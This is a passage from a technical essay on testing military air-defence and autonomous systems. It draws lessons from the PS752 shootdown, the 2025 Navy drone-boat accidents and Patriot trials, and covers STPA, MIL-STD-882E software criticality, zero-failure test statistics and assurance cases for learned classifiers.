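On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. According to DW, Iran's Civil Aviation Organization blamed a "human error" in aligning the unit's radar and, in a factual report that July, put the error at 107 degrees. Iran's final report gives 105 degrees.

Janes (2020) adds that the crew had moved the unit, a Tor-M1, and failed to realign it with north. They believed the aircraft was approaching "from 52°", or roughly southwest. A compass bearing of 52 degrees is northeast, so the figure is probably the aircraft's course. An aircraft on that course approaches from 232 degrees, which is southwest. Subtracting the 107-degree error gives 125 degrees, which is southeast, where the airport was, so the published figures are consistent. For an aircraft 10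 kilometres away, an error of 105 degrees puts the displayed position almost 16 kilometres from the true one.

The unit still hit the aircraft, presumably because it guided its missiles by directions relative to itself and didn't need to know where north was. If so, firing at a practice target would not have exposed the misalignment either. Comparing the unit's tracks with another radar's would have revealed it.

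Such a comparison was possible in principle. FlightGlobal reports that the military sector had the flight plan and that the civil-military coordination centre was receiving civil radar data. Janes reports that the crew tried to notify the air-defence coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but recordings indicate the message never arrived. Staff there, who had cleared the flight, might have noticed the mistake. According to *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of a Canadian government review, Iran has not shown whether anyone passed the civil flight data to the missile unit.

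*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the Canadian team's report, accepts part of Iran's account. It concludes that the operator likely failed to align the unit properly, or to notice and correct the error in the six hours after deployment. But it argues that such a large error should have been obvious to the unit's immediate commanders, who very likely communicated with the unit about earlier departures too. Iran says the unit was on standby until about four minutes before the take-off roll, which would have left less time for that communication. Even so, the Canadian objection is a reason to doubt that one operator's mistake is a sufficient explanation, because the unit was supposed to work within a larger network.

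None of these accounts mentions a learned component, and a person identified the aircraft as a threat. The failure suggests three tests for any mobile battery. After each move, the crew should compare its tracks of a few airliners with civil radar data. Testers should block a message to the command post and check that the sender gets an alarm. They should also cut the link completely and see whether the crew can still fire at an unidentified aircraft. *Forensic's Factual Analysis* summarises Iran's final report as listing firing against procedure among the errors, so the procedure alone did not prevent the launch.

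### From single messages to full exercises

Testers usually begin with cheap tests of a few connections, then gradually add real equipment and people. The table shows what each kind of test can reveal.

| Test | Real parts | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface check | Code that sends and reads messages | Wrong units, reference frames and meanings | Heavy load, long sequences of events |
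| Software simulation | The joined software, on ordinary computers | Conflicting rules, duplicate tracks, rare combinations | Delays on the weapon's own computers, effects missing from the simulator |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The weapon's computers and software | Late outputs under load, bad restarts, clocks that disagree | Misaligned antennas, the missile's real flight |
| Live trial | Sensors, aircraft and sometimes missiles | Misalignment, interference, unexpected radar echoes | Large attacks, rare events |
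| Mixed exercise | Some crews, sensors and aircraft | Poor coordination between units in heavy traffic | Sensor errors on the simulated objects |

When checking an interface, testers should choose a different, non-zero value for each field, such as a height of 1,200 metres, a speed of 70 metres per second and a direction of 140 degrees. A stationary object at sea level, due north of the radar, makes a poor test message because its height, speed and direction are all zero, and zero is the same in any unit. Testers then read the values in every program along the chain, including the operator's display.

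Simulation lets testers run thousands of cases overnight, but the simulator's developers may share the mistakes of the weapon's designers. If both teams think a data field holds height above the ground when the real radar sends height above sea level, every simulated case will pass. Feeding a few recordings from the real radar into the same software would expose the error.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can simulate airspace more crowded than any test range could afford to recreate with live flights. The Department's operational testers asked for such tests in their 2005 report on Patriot, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. The report describes five flight tests at White Sands, New Mexico, each against one or two targets. Three ended in interceptions. In one of the other two, the battery successfully shared its data with a missile-defence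 command network over a military radio link, but the interceptor missed.

The descriptions of these flights mention no friendly aircraft, although friendly sorties had far outnumbered enemy missiles in Iraq two years earlier. The testers concluded that evaluating a Patriot battalion, which controls several batteries, required simulators that could present it with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". They recommended fielding one or two more of these simulators as soon as possible, and testing Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with many kinds of aircraft, sensors and weapons.

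Friendly aircraft in a simulator have to behave realistically. If they all respond to identification friend or foe (IFF) queries and keep to their planned routes, the test omits the cases most likely to end in fratricide. Testers should include broken transponders, late route changes, and aircraft returning to base past several units, as in 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter.

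A mixed exercise combines what the Department of Defense calls live, virtual and constructive testing. Live elements are real crews and equipment in the field, virtual elements are real people in simulators, and constructive elements are computer-generated forces. For example, a battery crew might track two real aircraft on its radar while a computer adds 60 simulated ones and a second crew joins from a simulator hundreds of miles away.

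The simulated aircraft in such an exercise usually enter the chain after the antenna. If the radar is misaligned, the two real aircraft appear in the wrong places but the 60 simulated ones still appear in the right places, so a good score on the simulated aircraft gives no information about alignment. Testers also have to stop the software from merging a simulated hostile track with a real aircraft nearby. Every program in the chain should preserve a label that marks simulated tracks, and a physical block on the launchers should protect the real aircraft if a program loses the label.

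The US Air Force checks that hardware and software work together as part of developmental testing, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). When operational testers find a fault in an exercise, it helps if they can pass the recorded messages back to the developmental testers, who can replay them on the weapon's computers without the aircraft.

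### Drone boats off California

Three US Navy tests that required boats, control software and people to work together went wrong in 2025. In May, the Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and idled as a fail-safe, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025). Personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The boats ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software.

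The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report that the Journal saw, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately.

Anduril replied that large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company attributed the towing to a software fault, which it said it fixed before testing resumed. Anduril also called the failures reported in the press a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

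The company is right that integration tests should find faults, but a fault that stops a dozen boats at once may also show up when testers connect a dozen of their computers on shore, which leaves no boats to tow. Whether this fault would have appeared there depends on which inputs the boats rejected, and neither the Journal's passage nor Anduril's reply identifies them. Idling, the boats' fail-safe, may be safe for one boat in open water, but here it left a group of stationary boats that became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise.

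On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone accelerated past it and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy command told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

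Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled a safety lock, which let the drone boat switch to autonomy mode. In that mode, the drone had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was tied to one of them. It sped up, slowed down and crossed in front of the towboat, whose captain could not take control of it. Another captain moved his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked the man up. L3Harris, whose software ran the drone, said the operator did not work for the company.

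In the third incident, in July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea. A video shows the first boat adrift and the second approaching from starboard at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The footage alone does not show whether software or a remote operator was steering.

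A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both resulted from software failures and human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software, according to the full report on TRT World. This explanation fits Manson's account of the tow, but it rests on one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

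It is unknown whether a learned component contributed to any of the three incidents. Programmers probably wrote the 80-metre rule by hand, but the boats may also have used trained models to detect objects.

The May and July incidents suggest a further test, in which testers stop one boat in the path of another and check that the second goes around it. They should repeat this with the stopped boat's power off, because the other boats may depend on the position it normally transmits. Testing either boat alone would not reveal that dependence.

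GAO had already identified an organisational weakness that may have made such faults more likely. Its audit, completed in March 2025, found that no specific Navy office was responsible for the technologies that all kinds of uncrewed systems need, and that this work had too few resources, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. Late that year the Navy moved about 200 projects from 25 offices into one portfolio. This should make it clearer who is responsible when a boat and its software fail to work together, but the audit concerned management and does not show that an earlier reorganisation would have prevented the accidents.

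### Turning a control loop into tests

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous interactions before they cause an accident. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense includes STPA among the methods for planning tests. Analysts begin by naming the loss they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing which people and software control the system, what commands they give and what information they get back.

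For each command, the analysts ask how it could lead to the loss. The command might come in the wrong situation, too early, too late, or not at all. The analysts then look for possible causes throughout the diagram, including incorrect feedback. This can reveal how an accident could happen even when every part works as specified.

In the example of the June tow accident, the loss is an injury to the towing crew. The dock operator can send the drone boat two commands, "autonomy on" and "engine stop", and should receive its position, speed and mode. According to Manson, the towboat captain was in the most danger but could neither send a command nor take control. The table lists possible causes and tests, including some that investigators did not report.

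| Unsafe command | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "autonomy on" goes to a boat under tow | The operator presses the wrong button, and the boat has no sensor for the tow rope | Send the command to a tethered boat with its propeller disconnected, and check that the software rejects it |
| Missing: nobody sends "engine stop" | The captain has no stop control, and the dock operator cannot see the tow | Simulate a runaway boat and check that the captain can stop it without help |
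| Too early: "autonomy on" arrives before the crew releases the rope | The operator assumes that the tow has finished on schedule | Delay the release in a rehearsal, and check that the software waits for confirmation |
| Too late: "engine stop" arrives after the boat has gained speed | The radio link is busy, or the command waits behind other messages | Fill the link with traffic, and time the command from the button to the engine |

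The last test needs a deadline. Suppose the drone is 20 metres behind the towboat and accelerates towards it at 2 metres per second squared. Suppose also that once the engine stops, drag slows the drone at the same rate. It then needs as much distance to lose its extra speed as it took to gain it, so the engine must stop within the first 10 metres:

time = √(2 × 10 ÷ 2) = 3.2 seconds

If the captain takes 2 seconds to notice the danger and press a button, the radio, the software and the engine have a combined 1.2 seconds to respond. A stop command that always works but takes 3 seconds would fail this test.

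According to Isegoria, after the accident the programme added a physical button to the drone boats to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The button should prevent many of the wrong and early commands, but neither change lets the towing captain stop the engine.

Such a table is much easier to fill in after an accident. Before this one, a team might have drawn the diagram only for the open sea, where the autonomous part of the test was planned, and left out the tow. STPA can't show that the analysts have thought of every situation. Including the people who launch, tow and refuel the boats would at least make these jobs harder to forget.

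The same questions apply to a command to fire. In a Patriot test in November 2005, the battery fired two missiles at a target, then a third after receiving a false indication that a launch had failed. All three missed. In STPA's terms, the third launch was a command given in the wrong situation, caused by false feedback from the launcher. Testers can check for this error on the real computers by sending a false launch-failure message while two simulated missiles are in flight.

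### When one of the parts has learned from data

A learned component depends on the rest of the system in ways that a message format does not describe, because its behaviour varies with how closely its inputs resemble its training data. The Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) has separate frameworks for testing a model, its integration into a system, its use by people and its performance in operations. Separating them makes sense, because a model can pass its own test and then receive quite different inputs from the system around it. The systems-integration framework dates from April 2024, and the CDAO website still listed it in July 2026. The Department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems also has a section on the four frameworks.

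Suppose the port's camera gets new software that sharpens its pictures. The image size and the range of pixel values stay the same, so every interface check passes. But the classifier was trained on softer pictures and may label the sharper ones differently. A better detector could also cause harm. It might find drones farther away and pass on pictures only 8 pixels wide, a size missing from the classifier's training data. The number of false hostile labels might then rise even though the detector's test score improved.

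Testers can measure how a camera software update affects the classifier by keeping raw recordings of, for example, 1,000 friendly flights and passing them through both the old and the new software. Suppose the classifier produces 10 false hostile labels with the old software and 12 with the new. A flight-by-flight comparison might show a larger change than these totals suggest, with the update correcting 8 errors and adding 10 new ones, all on survey drones at dusk. The data has to be recorded before the camera software processes it, because replaying finished pictures would skip the updated software.

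Simulated pictures need a similar check. If the developers used the same simulator to make training data, the classifier may do better on simulated pictures than on real ones. Testers can film a real flight, recreate it in the simulator and compare the classifier's outputs on the two versions. Large differences would mean that the classifier's hardware-in-the-loop results do not apply at the port.

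A program can also misinterpret a confidence score it receives from another program. Suppose developers test the classifier on equal numbers of hostile and friendly drones, and 90 per cent of the objects that score 0.9 turn out to be hostile. But the port may have 73,000 friendly flights and only one attack a year. If the drones otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds that an object scoring 0.9 is hostile fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 73,000. Only about one such object in 8,100 would be hostile, but the ranking software might treat the score as a 90 per cent probability.

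The interface document should state the mix of objects for which a classifier's score is valid, and testers should compare scores with outcomes again whenever developers retrain the model. They should also check how the software combines scores. If hostile and friendly drones are equally common and two classifiers each report a 0.9 probability that a drone is hostile, a program that treats the scores as independent will calculate odds of 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent. But if the classifiers learned from the same footage and make the same mistakes, the second score adds almost no information, and the true probability stays near 90 per cent.

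Errors can also grow as they pass from one component to the next. Suppose a surveyor's drone flies across the port at 10 metres per second, and the camera delivers an image every 0.05 seconds. The detector misses the drone in five consecutive images, and in the fifth it reports a gull 10 metres from the drone's last detected position. The tracker assigns the gull to the drone's track because it is the nearest detection. The drone was last detected 0.25 seconds earlier, so the tracker calculates a speed of 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 metres per second. The classifier has learned that small drones at this speed are usually attack drones, so it labels the track hostile.

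The classifier's label would be reasonable if the speed were right. The detector may also be within its specification, since missing five images in 1,000 gives a detection rate of 99.5 per cent. Many trackers average their speed estimates over several detections, which would reduce the jump but could make the false speed last longer.

The next question is how often this happens. Suppose 5 per cent of friendly flights produce a track with such a jump, and the classifier labels 40 per cent of those tracks hostile, against 1 per cent of normal ones. The false hostile rate for the joined system is:

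0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

With 200 friendly flights a day, the system would falsely label about six as hostile, rather than the two predicted by testing the classifier alone on normal tracks. Multiplying the parts' accuracy rates would not give this result either, because it would ignore cases in which the tracker bridges a missed image without harm and cases in which a small error misleads the classifier.

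The calculation also shows that reducing jumps is a good way to lower the false hostile rate. Halving the number of tracks with jumps would bring the rate to 1.98 per cent with the same classifier, while eliminating all the classifier's errors on normal tracks would bring it only to 2 per cent. But testers can find the 40 per cent figure only by giving the classifier tracks from the real tracker, jumps included.

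## Deciding how much testing is enough

Testers can measure the combined system's error rate by feeding real tracks into a classifier. How far they can trust that rate depends on how many tracks they used and how they chose them. US system-safety practice sets how thorough the work on each software function must be, but not how many trials to run, so evaluators have to use statistics to determine that number.

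### Severity, control and rigour

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to have safety designs that follow Military Standard 882E. The standard dates from 2012, and its latest edition is a revision of 27 September 2023, according to a catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). That revision was meant to add civilian harm to the standard, according to Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023). The changes Hales lists don't affect the software rules, so the 2012 wording of those rules presumably still applies.

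For most hazards, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* has engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. For software, they combine severity with the degree of control the software has, because the probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and can't come from historical data. The table gives the resulting criticality index, from 1 (most critical) to 5. A catastrophic accident is one that could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million.

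| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can safely intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards, or an operator who must act at once, have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone or something else completes the command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
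| Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of design. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

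Errors by the port's drone classifier could kill somebody. In automatic mode, when nobody has time to intervene, the classifier gets index 1. Requiring an operator's consent may not change the index, because semi-autonomous software that could cause a death also gets index 1. To reach index 2, the design needs independent safeguards against each hazard, and an operator who sees only the classifier's label hardly counts as an independent safeguard.

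The standard does not forbid fielding software without completing these steps. If a programme leaves index 1 tasks undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then has to either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the high risk.

The standard does not quantify "in-depth" testing. Its guidance does give numerical bands for the probability of an accident, but which band applies depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose every false hostile label led to a shootdown, at the limit of 2.4 in a million sorties from the Iraq example. Per sortie, a catastrophic accident is then "remote" and the risk is serious. Per campaign of 41,000 sorties, the chance is nearly 10 per cent, so the accident is "probable" and the risk is high. The standard allows either unit, so evaluators should choose one before anyone has results to defend.

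### Where a learned component strains the scheme

Code analysis is the hardest requirement to apply to a trained model. One common method, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that labels a track hostile if it is fast and does not answer IFF, three tests are enough: a fast track with no reply, a slow track with no reply, and a fast track with a reply.

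The code that runs a neural network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and processing a single picture may execute nearly all of it. Testers could therefore reach full code coverage with a handful of pictures and learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on its parameters. Counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate has a similar weakness, since an active neuron can still contribute to a wrong label.

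Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), Navy safety engineers, conclude in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that the required tasks for a learned function at index 1 would "likely be impossible" to complete. They recommend reducing the function's authority until independent safeguards bring the function down to index 2.

This is good engineering if the safeguards work. But it removes the requirement to analyse the code even though the model is no easier to understand, so a programme has a reason to claim the lower index on paper. As Nagy and Sivapragasam acknowledge, the learned component may be the only part of the system that examines the data. An evaluator should ask for a test in which the model gives a wrong answer and the safeguard catches it.

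The Department has known about the gap for years. The January 2021 cover letter for a draft replacement, 882F, called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" (quoted in Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, proposes 14 tasks for learned functions across five stages of development. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reports that the Army's aviation and missile safety office has begun rewriting its own software rules, including those for judging severity, control and rigour.

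Progress on the standard has been slow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that 882F would follow only if the group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites 882E. Evaluators of learned components therefore have to justify much of their test plan themselves.

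### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

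(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Limit to demonstrate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 2.4 in a million | About 1.2 million |

The 95 per cent describes the test. The chance that a system that passes meets the limit may be different, because it also depends on how good such systems usually are.

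The rule is hard on suppliers as well as buyers, because a classifier that meets the limit can still fail the test. One with a true error rate of half the limit would pass the zero-failure test only 22 per cent of the time (e^(−1.5)), and one at a tenth of the limit would fail about one test in four. Allowing some failures in a longer run makes the test fairer. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 ÷ p trials, and allowing two raises it to about 6.3 ÷ p. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that means 47,000 or 63,000 trials instead of 30,000.

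Testers have to fix the permitted number of failures in advance. If they see one failure in 30,000 trials and then decide that one was acceptable, they no longer have 95 per cent confidence. Trying many versions of a model causes a similar problem. If a contractor tests 20 versions whose true failure rates are exactly at the limit, each on a fresh set of trials, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

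### What counts as a trial

Successive camera images show the same drone against nearly the same sky, so if the classifier gets one right, it will probably get the next one right too. A hundred ten-minute flights at 20 images a second give 1.2 million images, but because the images are not independent, they are not enough to demonstrate an error rate of 2.4 in a million. If the requirement concerns flights, the contractor has 100 trials. If none of them produces a false hostile label, the contractor can conclude only that fewer than about 3 flights in 100 would produce one.

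For a requirement that does concern images, statisticians can estimate how many independent images the recordings are worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number per flight and ρ is the correlation between errors within a flight. With 1.2 million images, 12,000 per flight and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of independent images is about 1,000. If a test produces no errors, ρ cannot be estimated from it, so the cautious choice is to count each flight as a single observation.

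Even separate flights may not be independent. A hundred flights over two days may all take place in the same haze, and a hundred flights by one survey firm may all use the same model of drone. Testers should spread the flights over days, seasons, operators and aircraft types. Otherwise the error rate they measure may be precise but apply only to one firm's drones in one week.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the system's future use, and an opponent who adapts breaks this assumption. Suppose a classifier misses attack drones in only 1 of 10,000 randomly chosen approaches. Attackers who found an approach that worked could use it every time, and the miss rate could rise from 0.01 per cent to nearly 100 per cent without any change in the classifier.

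Random trials estimate how often the system makes errors on the test distribution. Running more of them does not solve the problem of a determined opponent, who cares only whether an error exists and how hard it is to find. How often the system mislabels friendly aircraft as hostile depends less on the enemy, because friendly pilots aren't trying to cause that error. But friendly traffic also changes, for example when a new drone goes on sale or enemy attacks force aircraft onto new routes.

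### The limit of testing alone

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the much lower failure rates required in civil aviation, where a typical target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

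Butler and Finelli also considered whether redundancy could avoid the problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million. Engineers could then test each program separately, which is feasible. But they would have to know that the failures were independent, and measuring how rarely the programs fail together takes as much testing as the original problem.

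*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) had already provided evidence against assuming independence. In the experiment, 27 programs were written separately for a simplified missile-defence task, and each was run on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers had found the same inputs difficult.

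Other researchers accepted much of this and asked what further evidence could add. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, took a Bayesian approach, which starts from an initial belief about the failure rate and updates it with each result. Starting from near ignorance, the chance that a system will run for another s hours after t hours without a failure is:

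t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Strong evidence from before the run would raise this figure, but the conclusion would then rest mainly on that evidence.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) gave a more constructive reply in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They considered a complex program backed up by one simple enough that it might contain no faults. Suppose the complex program fails in 1 use in 10,000, and reviewers judge that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one has any fault. The chance that both fail is then at most 1 in a million. Multiplying is valid because the second number is the probability that the simple program has a fault, which doesn't depend on which inputs are difficult.

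This suits runtime assurance, where the monitor is the simple program. It doesn't help with a trained classifier by itself, since nobody expects one to be error-free. The 1 in 100 figure is also a judgement, and reviewers may be overconfident about code they helped to write.

For weapons, Butler and Finelli's argument matters most when the permitted failure rate is very low. A buyer can demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000 by collecting 30,000 independent recorded flights, if that many are available. Counting flights is not a feasible way to demonstrate a rate of 2.4 in a million, so the case for that rate must also include other kinds of evidence.

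### What can supplement live trials

Designed experiments cover many conditions in few trials. Instead of testing all 729 combinations of the port's six conditions at three levels each, testers could run a standard design of 18 trials. It includes every pair of levels from any two conditions twice, so 45 °C heat occurs with forty tracks, forty tracks with a lost link, and so on. Such a design could have exposed the Patriot clock fault, which required both a long run and a fast target. But 18 trials can include at most two thirds of the three-way combinations, so they might miss a fault that needs heat, load and a lost link together. They also provide little information about rare errors.

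Testers use boundary search to find the point where a system's behaviour changes. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies a survey drone at 800 metres but misclassifies it as an attack drone at 1,600. Testers try 1,200 metres, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. Ten steps narrow the boundary's location to within a metre. This is a far better use of ten trials than testing ten random distances, but it finds only one boundary along one line, and the classifier's output may change several times between the two distances. Testers also can't calculate an error rate from the results until they know how often survey drones fly at those distances.

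In adversarial testing, a team searches for inputs that cause errors. It is the most direct answer to an opponent who adapts, but organisations can easily leave it out. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a security team might check only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks the machinery, so that neither examines whether altered sensor data could mislead the model. If a team finds nothing in two weeks, evaluators learn only that the system withstood those people with that much time and access, and a real opponent may have years.

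Simulation can supply millions of trials, but they are useful only to the extent that the simulator resembles reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and real results for a self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated encounters with pedestrians, then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy. On the track, 62.5 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

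The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to try with the real car. It was much weaker as evidence of safety, because about one in 15 of its "safe" cases turned out to be unsafe. The track tests were few and included deliberately difficult cases, so this is not an estimate for ordinary driving. It still shows that the gap between simulation and reality can be much larger than the error rates in a weapon's requirements.

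Suppose a battery's software completes 1.2 million simulated sorties without an error. If the simulator misrepresents 1 real sortie in 1,000 in a way that matters, the test provides no evidence about those sorties, and errors in them alone could raise the error rate to many times the limit of 2.4 in a million. Showing through trials that such mismatches are rare enough would take about 1.2 million real sorties, which the simulator was supposed to replace.

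A model's estimate of its own reliability can also be wrong when the data change. Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental Air Force target-recognition program, trained on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, received images of several missiles from nearly overhead. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own confidence put the figure at 90 per cent. Testers who used that confidence to decide which simulated results to trust would have been badly misled.

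Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, so it needs no sampling. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it in *Reluplex* to 45 small neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. For most of the networks, they proved that the network would never advise that the way was clear if another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found counterexamples to other properties.

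Each of those networks had five inputs, such as distance and speed. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and nobody can define mathematically which images show a friendly drone. For an image classifier, a proof usually covers only small changes to a particular image. Formal verification is more useful for the simple software around the classifier. If a rule depends on three possible labels, four IFF states and three operating modes, a program can check all 36 combinations. The proof covers the rule, but not whether the radio reports the IFF state correctly.

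### An assurance case and its weakest link

None of these methods is enough alone, so evaluators need a way to judge what their combined results support. Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Their framework comes from the Department's AI office, the MITRE Corporation and Johns Hopkins University. The top claim is that the system will do what it should within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims, agree with those affected on what evidence each claim needs, and collect that evidence during development.

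The framework sets no acceptable levels of performance or risk, and it leaves the choice of test methods to developers. That makes it adaptable, but a programme could follow every step and still accept a weak argument. Its value depends on reviewers who look for places where one claim does not support another.

Here is a hypothetical argument that an air-defence battery meets the limit of 2.4 false hostile labels per million friendly sorties. The battery's design includes a written rule that blocks a hostile label whenever an aircraft has given a valid IFF reply.

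| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| A valid reply always blocks a hostile label | Formal check of the rule, then runs on the real computers | The reply attaches to only one of an aircraft's two duplicate tracks |
| At most 1 per cent of friendly sorties lack a valid reply | Records of 20,000 sorties in exercises | The equipment is in worse condition in war |
| Without a reply, the classifier mislabels at most 2.4 friendly sorties in 10,000 | 12,300 independent recorded flights with the replies removed, and no errors | Aircraft with real faults also fly differently |

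If all three claims hold, the overall rate is at most 1 per cent of 2.4 in 10,000, or 2.4 in a million. The rule reduces the test flights needed from 1.2 million to 12,300, because the classifier's errors matter only for aircraft without a valid reply. Testers can use ordinary recordings with the replies deleted, because the replies reach the software separately from the radar data. If the second and third claims each have 95 per cent confidence, there is at least 90 per cent confidence that both are true.

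The second claim is the weakest because it treats missing replies as faults in individual aircraft. The battery's own interrogator, the radio that sends the query, can also fail. Every friendly aircraft would then appear silent, and the battery could make up to 2.4 errors per 10,000 sorties across all its traffic. Over a campaign of 41,000 sorties, that is about 10 false hostile labels instead of 0.1. Even if the interrogator failed only 1 per cent of the time, the share of silent aircraft would roughly double, and so would the permitted error rate. A reviewer has good reason to question this claim, given that Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

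Another 100,000 recorded flights would strengthen the third claim but not the second. The programme would do better to add a self-test that detects a failed interrogator and stops the software from treating a missing reply as a sign of hostility. Testers could then disconnect the interrogator during a trial, measure how long the self-test takes to respond, and count the friendly aircraft that the battery labels hostile in the meantime.

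## Testing whether operators can oversee the system

If an assurance case relies on the operator to notice a wrong label and stop the shot, it needs evidence that the operator will do so. In 2003, Patriot crews in Iraq had the authority to stop two engagements of friendly aircraft but did not, and the Army had never tested whether they could do it in practice.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

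Patriot's job during the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

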